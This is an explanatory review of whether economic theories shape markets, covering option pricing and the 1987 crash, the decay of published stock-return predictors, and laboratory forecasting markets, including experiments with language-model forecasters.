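On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent and S&P 500 futures fell 29 per cent. Under the model's assumptions about how prices move, the odds against the fall in futures were 10¹⁶⁰ to one.

Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a product that Mark Rubinstein and other economists had developed from the same theory. A put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, protects an investor against a fall in prices. Portfolio insurers copied a put by trading, as the trader above copied a call, so they sold shares or index futures as prices fell.

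Under a simple version of the rule, a fund of $100 million that must not drop below $80 million keeps three times its safety margin in shares. It starts with a margin of $20 million, so it holds $60 million of shares. If shares fall 10 per cent, the fund is worth $94 million and its margin is $14 million. It may now hold only $42 million of shares but has $54 million, so it must sell $12 million. For one fund this is harmless. Official estimates put the assets under portfolio insurance at $60 billion or more, and if funds with $60 billion in total had all followed this rule, the same fall would have required $7.2 billion of sales, which would have pushed prices down and required further sales. The theory assumes that a trader can buy or sell without affecting the price, and that prices do not jump. When enough people rely on it at once, they can make both assumptions false, a pattern MacKenzie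 calls counterperformativity.

The presidential commission that investigated the crash estimated that portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures that Monday, roughly 40 per cent of the trading that did not involve floor traders. Selling on that scale can make a fall worse, but it is weaker evidence that the insurers caused this one, because share prices also collapsed in countries with little portfolio insurance, in several cases further than in New York.

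Option prices have fitted the Black-Scholes formula less well since the 1987 crash. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* shows that for options on the S&P 500 in January 1994, the implied volatility was higher the lower the strike price. Options that pay out only after a large fall had become expensive relative to the rest. MacKenzie reports that this "skew" is too large to be explained by the greater frequency of big price changes alone. He suggests that it also reflects dealers' fear of another crash, since the one in 1987 nearly bankrupted many of them.

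### Was the formula adopted because it was right?

The main objection is that traders may have learned a correct formula. Prices would then have approached it because it was roughly right, not because its use changed the market. Evidence from before 1973 gives this some support. The mathematician Edward Thorp was already trading shares and warrants, which are options that companies issue on their own shares, and regularly earned more than a safe return at little risk. This suggests that some options were mispriced before anyone could have used the published formula. Lower trading fees are another possible explanation, because they make it easier to profit from small discrepancies and would have drawn prices towards any sound formula.

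MacKenzie accepts part of this. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave half the proper price, he writes, people who sold options at that price would have lost money steadily and stopped using the formula. Profits and losses therefore limit performativity. But he denies that traders simply learned the truth, because the formula fit prices less well again after 1987, and a formula that was simply correct should have kept fitting.

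That reply is weaker than it looks, because its defender must explain why prices fitted the formula so closely before the 1987 crash, when large falls were already possible. The defender can say that a formula may be a good approximation in calm markets and a poor one when crashes are likely, and that the crash told traders something new about the world. But Biggs says that traders discovered in 1987 that the model underestimated volatility. If so, the close fit of the early 1980s arose partly because traders used the same formula, and it was little evidence that options were fairly priced. The later record does not look like steady learning either. Wallmeier (2017) describes a study of index options from 1986 to 2006 which found that prices often broke limits that any sensible investor should enforce. These violations were less common between 1988 and 1995, then became more common again.

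Evidence that separates adoption from truth has to come from cases where the two have different consequences. Early users' profits are no help, since people who trade on a correct formula and people who push prices towards a popular one can both make money at first. More useful evidence would be:

- what happened to prices when Black's sheets contained a mistake, since traders who were learning the truth would have ignored it;
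- whether the fit improved sooner for options that the sheets covered than for similar options they left out, with trading costs the same for both;
- whether prices came closer to what options later paid, as well as closer to the formula.

Even measuring the fit takes judgement. Rubinstein found one option on Polaroid shares trading at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed the same. He had to average such prices, and he left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when trading was often most frantic.

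### Theories about people

In 2005 the management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton extended the argument from prices to behaviour. They argued that the economic theory of self-interest can make people more selfish, through the incentives that organizations build on it, the norms it encourages and the language it supplies. In one experiment they drew on, students played the same game under two names. About two thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the "Community Game", and about one third when they called it the "Wall Street Game".

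Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in 2009 that belief alone is not enough to make a false theory last, since a theory has to fit human nature and the world well enough to work. The game is also weaker evidence than it seems, because players use its name to judge what to expect of each other, and a player who expects to be cheated may refuse to cooperate without having become more selfish.

Pay contracts are better evidence for the view of Ferraro and his colleagues. Biggs notes that economists once assumed that firms maximize profits, despite evidence to the contrary. Some of them then argued that companies should give managers share options so that managers would pursue profit, and companies did. A manager with such a contract has a reason to pursue profit whatever she thinks of economics. Still, people did not become the selfish agents described in textbooks. MacKenzie points out that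 the founders of the Chicago options exchange did a great deal of unpaid work for it, which purely selfish traders would have left to others.

### Fitting a model to a long series

A long series of share returns can be misleading if traders remove a pattern partway through it, and economic data can be misleading in the same way if policy changes. Suppose the economist in the inflation example keeps collecting data after the government changes its policy, and inflation now varies between 4 and 8 per cent. People expect 6 per cent, so unemployment is 7 per cent when inflation is 4 per cent, and 5 per cent when inflation is 8 per cent. A single line fitted to the data from both periods has a slope of −0.25, which is half the true effect of a surprise under either policy. The line also still wrongly implies that permanently higher inflation would reduce unemployment.

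Giving more weight to recent years fixes a model's short-term forecasts but not its policy advice. To advise on policy, an economist has to know when the policy changed and what people believed about it. She should also find out who else uses the model. An option formula tested only on Chicago prices from 1976 to 1986 would have looked very accurate, but the sample contained no crash, and many traders were using the formula to set the prices it was supposed to predict. The same question applies to the models banks used to judge mortgage risk before 2008, and to machine-learning systems that learn from data changed by their own predictions.

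## Do stock-market patterns fade because they are published?

Traders who used the option formula pushed prices towards those it gave, at least until 1987. Under the efficient-market view, a known pattern in share returns should instead fade, because traders who hear of it compete away its profits. Economists can test this on the hundreds of return predictors published in academic journals. A return predictor is a measurable trait of a share, such as a low price relative to the company's assets, that has been followed by higher or lower returns.

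To test a pattern, a researcher ranks all shares by the trait each month and divides them into five equal groups. The strategy buys the group that should do best and sells short the group that should do worst, which means borrowing those shares, selling them and buying them back later. If the first group gains 1.4 per cent in a month and the second gains 0.8, the strategy earns the difference, 0.6 per cent. It earns the same if the market slumps and the groups lose 3.6 and 4.2 per cent, so the result depends little on which way the market moves. The researcher averages the monthly differences over many years and divides the average by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could move it, to get the t-statistic. Researchers usually count a value of 2 or more as a finding.

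### Before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, compared the returns of 97 predictors from 80 studies across three periods. During the years that the original study covered, the average strategy earned 0.58 per cent a month. Returns were 26 per cent lower than this between the end of those years and publication, a gap that averaged 56 months, and 58 per cent lower after publication.

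The gap helps to separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of traders learning about the pattern. A researcher who tries many traits will find some that worked only by luck, and may adjust a real pattern until it fits the accidents of one period. Any benefit from this overfitting ends with the last month of the researcher's data, whether or not the study is published. McLean and Pontiff therefore took 26 per cent as the most that overfitting could explain, and attributed the other 32 points to traders who had learned of the pattern from the research. On this reasoning, 32 points is a minimum for the traders' effect, because some traders read drafts before publication and may have caused part of the earlier decline. The estimates changed a good deal as the study grew. A 2013 draft with 82 predictors put the two declines at about 10 and 35 per cent.

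Overfitting may explain less than 26 per cent. Returns were as high as before in the first twelve months after the original data ended, although patterns found by luck should have disappeared at once. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) similarly finds that returns take ten years to fall by 50 per cent, and attributes about 38 of those 50 percentage points to a real fall in the strategies' expected returns. But a real fall can have causes other than publication.

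McLean and Pontiff also looked for signs that traders were acting on the published research. Short sellers tend to bet more heavily against the shares a strategy sells than against those it buys, and this difference roughly tripled after publication. Trading volume in the shares concerned rose by almost a fifth, after allowing for the general growth in trading. A strategy's returns tended to move with those of other unpublished strategies before publication and with those of published ones afterwards, as they would if the same funds were trading all the published strategies. Luck cannot easily explain these changes. If awareness drives the decline, however, better-known studies should show larger declines, and an earlier version of the paper found that a study's citations explained little once it had allowed for the publication date. But citations measure attention from academics, and traders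 may read different things.

Trading costs should also matter, because they can make small patterns unprofitable to exploit. As expected, published strategies earned more when they relied on shares that are expensive or risky to trade, such as those of small companies and those with erratic prices. But these strategies had also earned more before publication. The result is therefore good evidence that trading costs allow pricing mistakes to persist, but weaker evidence that publication removes them.

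### Patterns that nobody had published

A stricter test needs similar patterns that no journal had published. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann looked for them in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022, results updated March 2025). They combined about 240 items from company accounts into some 29,000 ratios, such as the yearly change in a company's plant and equipment divided by its sales the year before. For each of 173 published predictors, they kept every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 over the years the original study had used, which left about 6,000 mined patterns per predictor. They then scaled every strategy so that it earned 1 per cent a month in the original period.

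After the original period, the published predictors earned 0.52 per cent a month and the mined patterns earned 0.50. Returns on both fell over the first five years and were flat over the next five. If publication had removed a third of their returns, the published predictors should have ended up well behind the mined patterns, but they ended up slightly ahead.

Publication could still be the cause if something else happened to cut the mined patterns' returns by the same amount. Overfitting is the obvious candidate, because a search through 29,000 ratios is bound to turn up some that worked by luck, but two results from Chen and colleagues count against it. First, they repeated the search on 3,160 strategies built from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, which cannot contain any real information. The best of these earned about nothing afterwards, while the accounting patterns kept half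 their return. Second, they picked out the strongest kinds of accounting ratio in data for 1963 to 1980. Patterns that had worked only by luck would have failed from 1981, but these lost nothing on average from 1981 to 2004. Their returns then typically fell to between 20 and 50 per cent of the original level.

### Overlap with published research

The mined patterns may still be a poor comparison group, because they resemble the published ones. The twenty strongest kinds of ratio in the 1963–1980 data all belonged to themes that journals covered, mostly later, such as companies' investment, share issues and inventories. If a study shows that companies whose assets grow quickly have poor returns, funds that sell those companies' shares will shrink the profit on every ratio that picks out the same companies, including ratios nobody has written about. The study would then have reduced profits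 in both groups, and comparing them would hide its effect.

Mined patterns unlike any published one did not hold up better, as they should have if overlap of this kind were behind the result. Chen and colleagues first dropped every mined strategy whose returns had a correlation above 0.1 with those of its matched predictor, and the comparison barely changed. They then set apart the mined strategies that had a correlation above 0.5 with any earlier published predictor. Among the rest, those with stronger original evidence did about as well as the published predictors, and those with weaker evidence did somewhat worse.

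This answers most of the objection, but the check covers only earlier studies, so a later one could still have drawn traders to a mined pattern. Funds also search the same company accounts and have little reason to publish what they find. If they had already discovered the mined patterns, traders' awareness could have destroyed the profits in both groups even without journal publication.

### The break around 2004

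At about this time, computers and data also became cheaper, fast internet spread, and automated trading cut the cost of buying and selling American shares. Chen and colleagues divided the history of their 173 predictors in three ways to see which date best fitted the decline.

| Where the history is divided | Average date | Monthly return before | Monthly return after | Predictors that weakened |
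|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the original study's data | February 2000 | 0.72% | 0.37% | 85% |
| Spread of fast internet | December 2004 | 0.71% | 0.31% | 88% |
| Date that best fits each predictor's returns | March 2001 | 0.80% | 0.25% | 82% |

All three fit about equally well, and the returns are too noisy to distinguish them. A typical strategy's monthly return has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the standard error of its average over five years is 3.5/√60, or about 0.45 points. That is larger than the decline in the first row.

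Pooling the predictors gives a more precise estimate. Among those that journals had not attributed to risk, returns fell by 43 per cent after the original data ended. When Chen and colleagues allowed for a general drop after 2004, the fall linked to the end of the original data was 3 per cent, with a standard error of 13 points, while the drop after 2004 was 57 per cent of the original return. This suggests that the calendar year mattered much more than the date of any particular study.

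McLean and Pontiff had reached a different answer by comparing strategies within the same month, so that market conditions in that month could not explain why published strategies earned less than unpublished ones. The decline after publication was still 53 per cent. The two tests differ in several ways. One measures the decline from the end of a study's data and includes ten more years of returns, while the other measures it from publication. Neither has enough cases to settle the question. Half of McLean and Pontiff's predictors had been published by 2001, so few unpublished ones remained after 2004 for comparison.

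In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2017) found that, for 231 patterns in American shares, allowing for a trend over time, or for each month separately, removed a substantial part of the decline after publication but not all of it. That seems the fairest reading of the American data, and it would make 32 points too high an estimate of the effect of publication alone.

Profits have also faded in strategies that traders knew long before academics wrote about them. In pairs trading, a trader buys the one of two shares that has lagged, when the two usually move together, and sells the other short. According to *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability*, a blog post by Systematically Biased, a team at the bank Morgan Stanley was using this strategy in the 1980s, a 2006 paper made it popular among academics, and its profits weakened sharply after the early 2000s, along with those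 of many other strategies.

### Which strategies fade most

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, compared strategies to see what those that faded most had in common. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return by how much that return varies. Of the 72 published strategies they rebuilt, 60 had worked reasonably well in the original period, and the Sharpe ratios of those 60 fell by an average of 43 per cent after publication.

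The year of publication alone accounted for 30 per cent of the differences in how much of their Sharpe ratio strategies kept. On the fitted line, a strategy published in 1990 keeps its whole Sharpe ratio and one published in 2000 keeps half. Later strategies may have kept less because researchers ran out of real patterns and began publishing ones that arose by chance, or because hedge funds became quicker to copy what they read. The trend could also reflect the general decline after 2004. The American data end in 2014, so a strategy published in 1990 had fourteen good years before the decline, and one published in 2005 had none.

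Signs of overfitting accounted for another 15 per cent. Strategies faded more if their formula took more than two steps to calculate, or if much of their profit came from a few shares. Falck and colleagues tested for the second problem by deleting the most profitable 0.1 per cent of positions each month and recalculating the Sharpe ratio. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy, such as the size of the companies involved, added only about 2 percentage points to the 45 already explained.

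That last figure concerns differences between strategies, so it is weaker evidence against the trading explanation than it looks. If traders had cut every strategy's return by 40 per cent, ease of trading would explain none of the differences, even though trading had caused the whole decline. Falck and colleagues also suggest that returns fall too early for new investors' money to be the cause, since the drop begins about eighteen months before publication. Drafts could explain some of that early drop, because McLean and Pontiff's predictors appeared on SSRN, a website where economists post drafts, about a year before they reached a journal.

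Overfitting is probably worse when the designer is selling the strategy. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) reports a study of 215 commercially promoted strategies, whose median Sharpe ratio was 73 per cent lower in live trading than in the back-test.

Changing market conditions could also weaken a strategy, even without copying or overfitting. *Measuring Strategy-Decay Risk* (2026) rates strategies by their worst risk-adjusted return in any distinct period of market history, and finds that those with the best long-run record do not always hold up best in bad periods. A researcher who happens to study a strategy during its good years will report a higher return than the strategy earns later. McLean and Pontiff's data give a hint of this, since strategies did better in the last twelve months of the original study periods than in the months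 before.

### The same studies, read abroad

Investors in any country can read finance journals, so foreign markets offer a useful check on whether publication makes patterns fade. Jacobs and Müller tested their 231 patterns in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. Returns in the United States fell by about 60 per cent after publication. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable fall, and pooling them in different ways gave changes ranging from a 6 per cent drop to a 36 per cent rise. Jacobs and Müller reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2020, which covered 241 patterns.

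Returns abroad are evidence against overfitting as the main explanation. Researchers found almost all of the patterns in American data, so lucky finds should not have worked elsewhere. But the average strategy earned 0.49 per cent a month abroad over the whole period, not far below the 0.58 per cent it earned in the United States.

The result also rules out the idea that knowing about a pattern is enough to end it. People must also be able to act on a forecast, and Jacobs and Müller think that traders abroad face higher barriers, including the cost of selling short, currency risk and a smaller choice of shares. To test this, they looked only at large companies in six big foreign markets, where the barriers should be lowest. Returns from the patterns there fell by slightly more than a quarter after publication, against about 60 per cent for large American companies. The foreign decline is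 in the expected direction but is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Fast internet and cheap computers reached other rich countries too, so they alone cannot explain why American returns fell the most. From 2004 to 2015 the average strategy, weighted towards large companies, earned 0.16 per cent a month in the United States and 0.38 per cent elsewhere. The amount of money in funds that trade on such patterns may explain the difference, but Jacobs and Müller found only partial support for that.

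Falck and colleagues report less favourable results for foreign markets. In eight of them, after an adjustment for the smaller number of shares, the strategies had about 40 per cent of their original American Sharpe ratio. The study's foreign price data begin only around 2000, so, unlike Jacobs and Müller, Falck and colleagues could not compare results before and after publication in the same market.

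### Signals from language models

Within a few years, traders have adopted a new kind of signal from language models. A researcher has a model judge whether a news headline is good or bad for a company's shares, then buys the shares with good news and sells short those with bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that GPT-4's judgements predicted how prices would drift after their first reaction, especially for small companies and bad news. In the October 2025 version of the paper, they report that the strategy's returns declined as the use of language models spread. Lopez-Lira told i3-invest (*Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*) that the basic strategy had probably stopped working already, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

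The decline fits the efficient-market prediction, and its timing fits more closely than for most academic predictors because adoption was so fast. But adoption has risen in most years, so anything else that changed over the same period could produce the same correlation. The 2004 problem is the same but covers a longer period.

Back-tests of language models can also mislead because, as *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) warns, a model's training text may contain the outcomes it is asked to predict. A model trained on text from 2021 could "predict" the fall in airline shares in 2020 because that text describes it. Its returns would look high up to the end of the training text and poor afterwards, which would resemble decay even if no trader had copied the strategy. Only headlines newer than the training text give a fair test. Results in live markets are modest so far. *Large Language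 Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that recommendations from simple prompts gave inconsistent returns and were right only slightly more often than chance. Traders may have used up the signal, or simple prompts may never have found much of one.

### Why some of the return survives

Trading costs keep part of a pattern from being traded away. Suppose a strategy earns 0.58 per cent a month before costs and costs 0.25 per cent a month to run. Traders will exploit it until its return before costs falls to about 0.25 per cent, and a researcher who ignores costs will conclude that more than 40 per cent of the pattern has survived. The predictors McLean and Pontiff studied still earned an average of 0.26 per cent a month after publication.

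Selling short adds to the cost, because the trader has to find a lender, pay a fee, and return the shares on demand. Small companies' shares are often the hardest to borrow, and Falck and colleagues found that strategies faded less when they involved selling small companies' shares short. Taken alone, the size of these companies explained about 11 per cent of the differences in how much strategies faded, but it explained little once the researchers allowed for the year and for overfitting.

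The remaining profit is also uncertain. A strategy that earns an average of 0.26 per cent a month, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, makes about 3 per cent a year and has roughly a two in five chance of losing money in any year. Fund managers know that clients may withdraw their money after a bad year, so many will invest only a little in such a strategy.

Part of the return could be compensation for risk, which publication should not remove. The evidence for this is poor. Chen and colleagues found that the studies behind the 173 predictors attributed only 20 per cent of them to risk and 61 per cent to investors' mistakes. The risk-based predictors then lost about 66 per cent of their return, compared with 43 per cent for the rest. There were only 34 risk-based predictors and the difference is barely significant, but they clearly did not last better. Either the published studies had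 mislabelled investors' mistakes as risk, or the risks had changed.

### A test that would isolate awareness

The studies so far compare patterns that differ in more than publicity. Researchers could fix this by finding 200 patterns with a single method, storing them in a sealed archive, and publishing 100 at random. Overfitting, cheaper trading and changing markets would affect both groups alike, so a later gap in returns would measure the effect of publication. If publication removes 32 per cent of a return of 0.58 per cent a month, the gap should be about 0.19 percentage points a month. After five years its standard error would be about 0.06 points if the patterns were nearly independent, so the effect would be easy to detect.

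Real patterns are related, however, so funds that traded on a published pattern would also affect related unpublished ones. The researchers would have to publish or withhold whole families of patterns together, such as all those involving inventories. That leaves fewer independent comparisons, so the experiment would need more patterns or more years. The researchers should also record who downloads the studies, because a study that no fund reads cannot test the effect of awareness. They should track short selling too, because heavy shorting of the stocks that a withheld pattern predicts will do badly would suggest that funds had found the pattern on their own.

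Few academics would agree to leave a finding unpublished for five years. Random delays of one to four years might be more acceptable, and would still separate the date when traders learn of a pattern from the date when the researcher's data end. Either way, the result would apply to a market where many funds search for patterns themselves, so one more published study probably matters less than it did in 1985.

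## Do markets driven by forecasts settle down? Evidence from laboratory markets

In a laboratory market, researchers can choose an asset's fundamental value and record every forecast, so they can see whether forecasters lead the price towards that value. Records of real share prices cannot show this, because nobody knows the shares' fundamental value. Researchers can use laboratory results to compare Muth's view that individual forecasting errors mostly cancel out with Soros's view that these errors can reinforce each other.

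Researchers usually study this question with learning-to-forecast experiments, which the economists Ramon Marimon and Shyam Sunder pioneered in 1993. People at separate computers predict a price, round after round. A program makes any trades for them, and the average of their forecasts sets the price. The researchers pay them only for accuracy. Participants see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not other people's. The researchers tell them in words how the market works, for example that higher forecasts raise the price, but don't give them the formula.

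### Two markets that differ by one sign

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describe an experiment with 78 people, mostly students, at the University of Amsterdam. The participants formed 13 markets of six, and each market ran for 50 rounds. In six of the markets the rule was

price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + noise,

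and in the other seven it was

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + noise.

The noise is a random number, usually smaller than 1. The first rule has negative feedback, as in Muth's crop market. The second has positive feedback, as in a share market, where traders who expect a high price buy and so push the price up. The only fixed point under both rules is 60.

If the average forecast is 70 and noise is ignored, the price is 50.5 under negative feedback, an error of 19.5, and 69.5 under positive feedback, an error of only 0.5. The forecast is equally far from the fundamental value in both markets, but participants have reason to doubt it only under negative feedback. Pay fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7, so six people who all forecast 70 would earn nothing under negative feedback and more than 99 per cent of the maximum under positive feedback.

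In the negative-feedback markets, prices swung widely for a few rounds and then settled close to 60, usually well before the tenth round. In the positive-feedback markets, participants agreed with each other sooner but on the wrong price. Most of them were forecasting within 5 per cent of the market price by the fourth round, compared with the eighth under negative feedback. But the price drifted slowly above and below 60, and in some markets it was still doing so at the end. Earnings were close to the maximum in almost all markets of both kinds, so most participants in markets with the wrong price had little financial reason to change their forecasts.

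### Prices that almost confirm themselves

Cars Hommes, an economist who helped run the experiment, calls such outcomes "almost self-fulfilling" equilibria. In *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (2013), he points out that under the second rule every price is nearly self-fulfilling. If everyone forecasts 90, the price is 88.6. Only a shared forecast of 60 comes exactly true, but people who see a small error each round can easily put it down to chance.

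Muth had argued that a wrong price would attract someone who could forecast better and profit from it. Under positive feedback, that person may earn less than the crowd. Suppose one of six participants works out that the asset is worth 60 and forecasts 60, while the other five forecast 70. The average forecast is 68.3, which leads to a price of 67.9. The informed participant's forecast is off by 7.9 and she earns nothing, while the others are off by 2.1 and earn 91 per cent of the maximum. To earn more, she has to predict what the others will forecast, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

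Following trends also produces accurate forecasts under positive feedback. Suppose the price has risen from 62 to 64, and everyone expects the next rise to be 1.3 times as large, which gives a forecast of 66.6. The price rises slightly more than last time, to 66.3, so the forecast was nearly right. The price falls short of the forecast by one twenty-first of the forecast's distance from 60. This shortfall is only 0.3 here, but it grows as the price climbs, until it exceeds the expected rise and the price turns down. Under negative feedback the same forecast would produce a price of 53.7, and the participants would soon stop following trends.

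Hommes explains both results with a model in which people switch between four simple forecasting rules according to which has recently been most accurate. In a simulation of the negative-feedback market, more than 90 per cent of forecasters end up using a cautious rule that averages the last price and their own last forecast. In the positive-feedback market, trend-following rules come to dominate. So Muth was right about the kind of market he wrote about, in which crop growers faced negative feedback and a shared mistake hurt them at once.

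### Above 900

Hommes and three colleagues had also studied a market closer to a stock exchange. Six people advise pension funds on a share that pays an average of 3 per round, when the interest rate is 5 per cent a round, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. The price this round depends on what the advisers expect for the next one:

price now = (average forecast for next round + 3)/1.05.

In the first version, published in 2005, robot traders always forecast 60, and their weight in the average grew as the price moved away from 60, reaching about 26 per cent at a price of 120. Even with this stabilizing force, the markets behaved in three ways. The price moved slowly towards 60 in one group, oscillated for all 50 rounds in another, and oscillated with gradually shrinking swings in a third.

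The 2008 version had no robots, and five of the six groups produced very large bubbles. In one group, the price rose above 900, more than 15 times the fundamental value. The program rejected any forecast above 1,000, which participants discovered only when they tried to enter one, and the price then crashed. Because of this limit, the experiment is poor evidence of how high such a bubble would go or when it would end by itself.

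Prices went so much higher here partly because participants had to forecast two rounds beyond the last price they had seen. Suppose the price has just risen from 95 to 100, and everyone expects it to keep rising by 5 each round. They forecast 105 for this round and 110 for the next. But this round's price depends on the forecast for the next one, so it is (110 + 3)/1.05 = 107.6, a rise of 7.6. If everyone now expects it to rise by 7.6 each round, the next rise is 12.2. Each forecast turns out too low, and people who raise their forecasts in response make the price climb faster.

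Rational expectations also allow one kind of bubble in this market. If everyone expects the price's distance from 60 to grow by 5 per cent a round, it will, and their forecasts will be correct. But such a bubble starting at 70 would take about 91 rounds to reach 900. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested the bubbles that human participants produced in the 2008 experiment and found that four of the five grew significantly faster than 5 per cent a round.

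### A hundred forecasters instead of six

In a market of six participants, one reckless forecaster can move the price substantially, and six errors may be too few to cancel out. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2019), in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, therefore linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to create six markets of 92 to 104 people, and compared them with 13 markets of six people. The asset's fundamental value was 66.

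| Market size | Stable | Bubble peaking at about 3–4 times fundamental value | Bubble peaking above 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 people | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 92–104 people | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Large groups were about as prone to bubbles as small ones, although six large markets are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In one stable market of 103 people, individual errors mostly cancelled out, so the average forecast was wrong by only about 3, while the typical individual forecast was wrong by about 21. In a market of 104 people with a very large bubble, the typical individual error was about 144, and the average forecast was still wrong by about 111 because most participants made the same mistake.

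The experiment also included a warning. When the price passed three times the fundamental value, each participant had a 25 per cent chance in each round of seeing the message "Experts say the stock market is overvalued." In the first bubble of each market, people who saw the first warning raised their forecasts by an average of 13, compared with 50 for those who did not. The difference is only marginally significant, and people who had read the warning still expected the price to rise. Six of the eight small markets that received warnings turned down before the price reached the ceiling, but only one of the three large markets did. Far fewer small groups had very large bubbles than in the 2008 experiment. The warnings may explain this, but the 2019 experiment had no small groups without warnings for comparison.

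### Trading and building

When a program turns every forecast into a sensible order, a laboratory market might look calmer or wilder than it would if people traded for themselves. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2017), in *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments*, divided 144 people among 24 markets. In eight markets participants only forecast, in eight they only chose how much to buy or sell, and in eight they did both. The price was off its fundamental value by an average of 9.5 per cent with forecasting alone, 24.7 per cent with trading alone, and 36 per cent with both.

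The third figure depends heavily on one market, in which the price reached 225 when the fundamental value was 66. Without that market, the average is about 24 per cent, the same as for trading alone. The evidence that trading made prices less accurate is stronger because it comes from all 16 markets with trading. Most participants who did both tasks did not choose the trades that their own forecasts implied.

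In an older kind of experiment, which Vernon Smith and two colleagues introduced in 1988, people trade a share that pays a dividend in each of 15 rounds and then expires. Its fundamental value falls every round, but prices typically rise well above it and then crash. Critics later found that the bubbles disappeared when the value stayed constant, or when the instructions compared the share to one in a gold mine that was running out. They concluded that the participants had been confused. This objection applies less to the markets of Bao and colleagues, where the fundamental value never changes.

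Housing markets combine both kinds of feedback. Speculators who expect higher prices buy, which pushes prices up, while builders who expect higher prices build, which pushes prices down. In *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, Bao and Hommes (2015) varied how strongly building responds to expected prices. The table adds the negative-feedback markets of Heemeijer and colleagues for comparison.

| Market | Strength of feedback | Price if everyone expects 70 | Markets that settled near 60 |
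|---|---|---|---|
| Crop market | −0.95 | 50.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Housing, building responds strongly | 0.71 | 67.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Housing, building responds weakly | 0.86 | 68.6 | 0 of 5 |
| Housing, no building | 0.95 | 69.5 | 0 of 4 |

So positive feedback prevents a market from settling only when it is strong enough that a wrong belief nearly makes itself true. In this experiment, the threshold lies between 0.71 and 0.86. The markets with strong building took 27 to 42 rounds to settle, much longer than the crop markets.

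Evidence from real cities is less clear. Las Vegas had a large boom and bust in the 2000s even though building there responds readily to prices. Bao and Hommes suggest that builders in such places may build too many houses during a boom and so deepen the bust. Their experiment could not produce this effect, because houses built in one round did not stay on the market in later rounds.

### More rounds, less time

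Fifty rounds may be too few for people to learn. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, ran markets for about 150 rounds, with robot traders that had little influence until prices were very far from fundamental value. Participants had 25 seconds for each forecast in 12 markets and six seconds in the other 19.

In the first 50 rounds, all 12 of the slower markets fluctuated widely. Only two of the 19 fast markets were more volatile than the calmest slow one. Judging by their forecasts, hurried people mostly repeated the last price, though the researchers had thought that hurrying might make forecasts worse. One participant reported having "no time to think" and entering the last price nearly every time. Repeating the last price keeps the price near where it is, and the pull towards fundamental value slowly brings it back. People in the slower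 markets had 25 seconds, which gave them time to spot a trend and extend it.

Over the next hundred rounds the two kinds of market became more alike. Prices in the slower markets became more stable, though some bubbles returned after a quiet spell. In some of the fast markets, participants learned to follow trends and produced late bubbles. By the last 40 rounds the difference in volatility was no longer significant, although prices in the fast markets were still closer to fundamental value. Muth's prediction is therefore more accurate when people have time to learn, as long as nothing else changes. In these markets the fundamental value stayed the same for 150 rounds, which gave participants an unusually good chance to find it.

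### Language models as forecasters

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the experiment of Heemeijer and colleagues with language models instead of people. Each market had six copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Like people, the models followed trends under positive feedback but not under negative feedback. Under positive feedback, prices swung widely and slowly with GPT-3.5 but quickly settled a little above 60 with GPT-4. Copies of a model also varied less in their forecasting rules than people did.

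Markets of GPT-4 copies settled when the copies could reread their reasoning from three or five earlier rounds, but not when they could reread only one. In a GPT-3.5 market, a random slip ended a long bubble when one copy lowered its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price to go up.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in the market without robots, where most human groups had produced very large bubbles. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. In markets of six copies of one model, five models produced bubbles. Three, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their copies made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models are most prone to bubbles when they are capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not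 to rely on the fundamental value. They also cite several 2025 studies in which language models produced smaller bubbles than people or traded close to fundamental value.

But mixing different models could produce bubbles even when most of the models were stable in markets of their own. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles in markets of their own, but about half the mixed runs produced one. Some models that had forecast 60 in markets of identical models began to follow the trend once other models had started one. Following the trend made sense for each of them, for the same reason that the informed participant in the earlier example would have done better to match the others' forecasts.

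Another test placed either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model that reliably produces bubbles. Both started with forecasts near 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash predicted the others' likely forecasts and earned an average of 536 points a round against their 388, but it made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini made more conservative forecasts and calmed the market, but it earned 320 points against the others' 406.

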